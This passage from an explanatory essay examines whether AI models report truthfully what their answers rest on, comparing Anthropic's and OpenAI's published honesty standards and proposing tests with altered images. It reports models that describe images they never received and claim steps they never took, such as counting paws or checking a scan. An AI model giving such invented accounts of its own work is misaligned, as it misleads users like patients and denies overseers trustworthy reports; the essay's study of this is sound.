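A tester can check a self-report by changing the input. If a model's stated basis for an answer is mainly the scan, using a different scan should often change the answer, while removing the patient's history should have less effect. Evans and colleagues hope that users could question a truthful system about its earlier statements, for instance by asking whether a trusted third party would find one misleading. That works only if the follow-up answers are also truthful, so it can't replace tests with altered images for checking what an answer was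 based on.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish standards that apply to reports of this kind. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) tells the model to avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". It also forbids the model from trying to create false impressions, including through "technically true statements" and "misleading implicature". This rule covers an unqualified answer of "four" that falsely implies the model looked at the legs.

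The rule against false impressions concerns what Claude "tries" to do, so a model that misstates its grounds without trying to mislead might not break it. Anthropic also wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour. A model that writes "I zoomed in and counted each paw" without zooming or counting fails that standard, even if it wasn't trying to mislead.

The constitution also partly supports the objection that users may expect only a best guess. Claude isn't being deceptive if it answers within a framework that is clear from the context, such as explaining what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot. A guess in a picture quiz could qualify, but an invented description of a patient's mole could not, because the patient couldn't tell from the context that it was a guess.

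OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists honesty and transparency among the five core values in the version of October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". "Does" covers statements such as "I can see" and "I checked the scan", which are claims about what the model did. As summarised, the standard doesn't depend on whether the model meant to mislead.

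*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The difference may matter less than it seems for reports about images, since a model that claims to have seen something it never received violates both companies' documents. Anthropic's text is more explicit about misleading implications, while OpenAI's summary applies more directly to unintended misstatements about what the model did.

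Neither company says that its models always meet its standard. Anthropic writes on the web page for *Claude’s Constitution* that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The models that described missing images in the Phantom-0 test came out before either document, so the test doesn't show how well newer models comply. Repeating it with current models would check the clearest cases, but checking the rest would require pairs of original and edited pictures.
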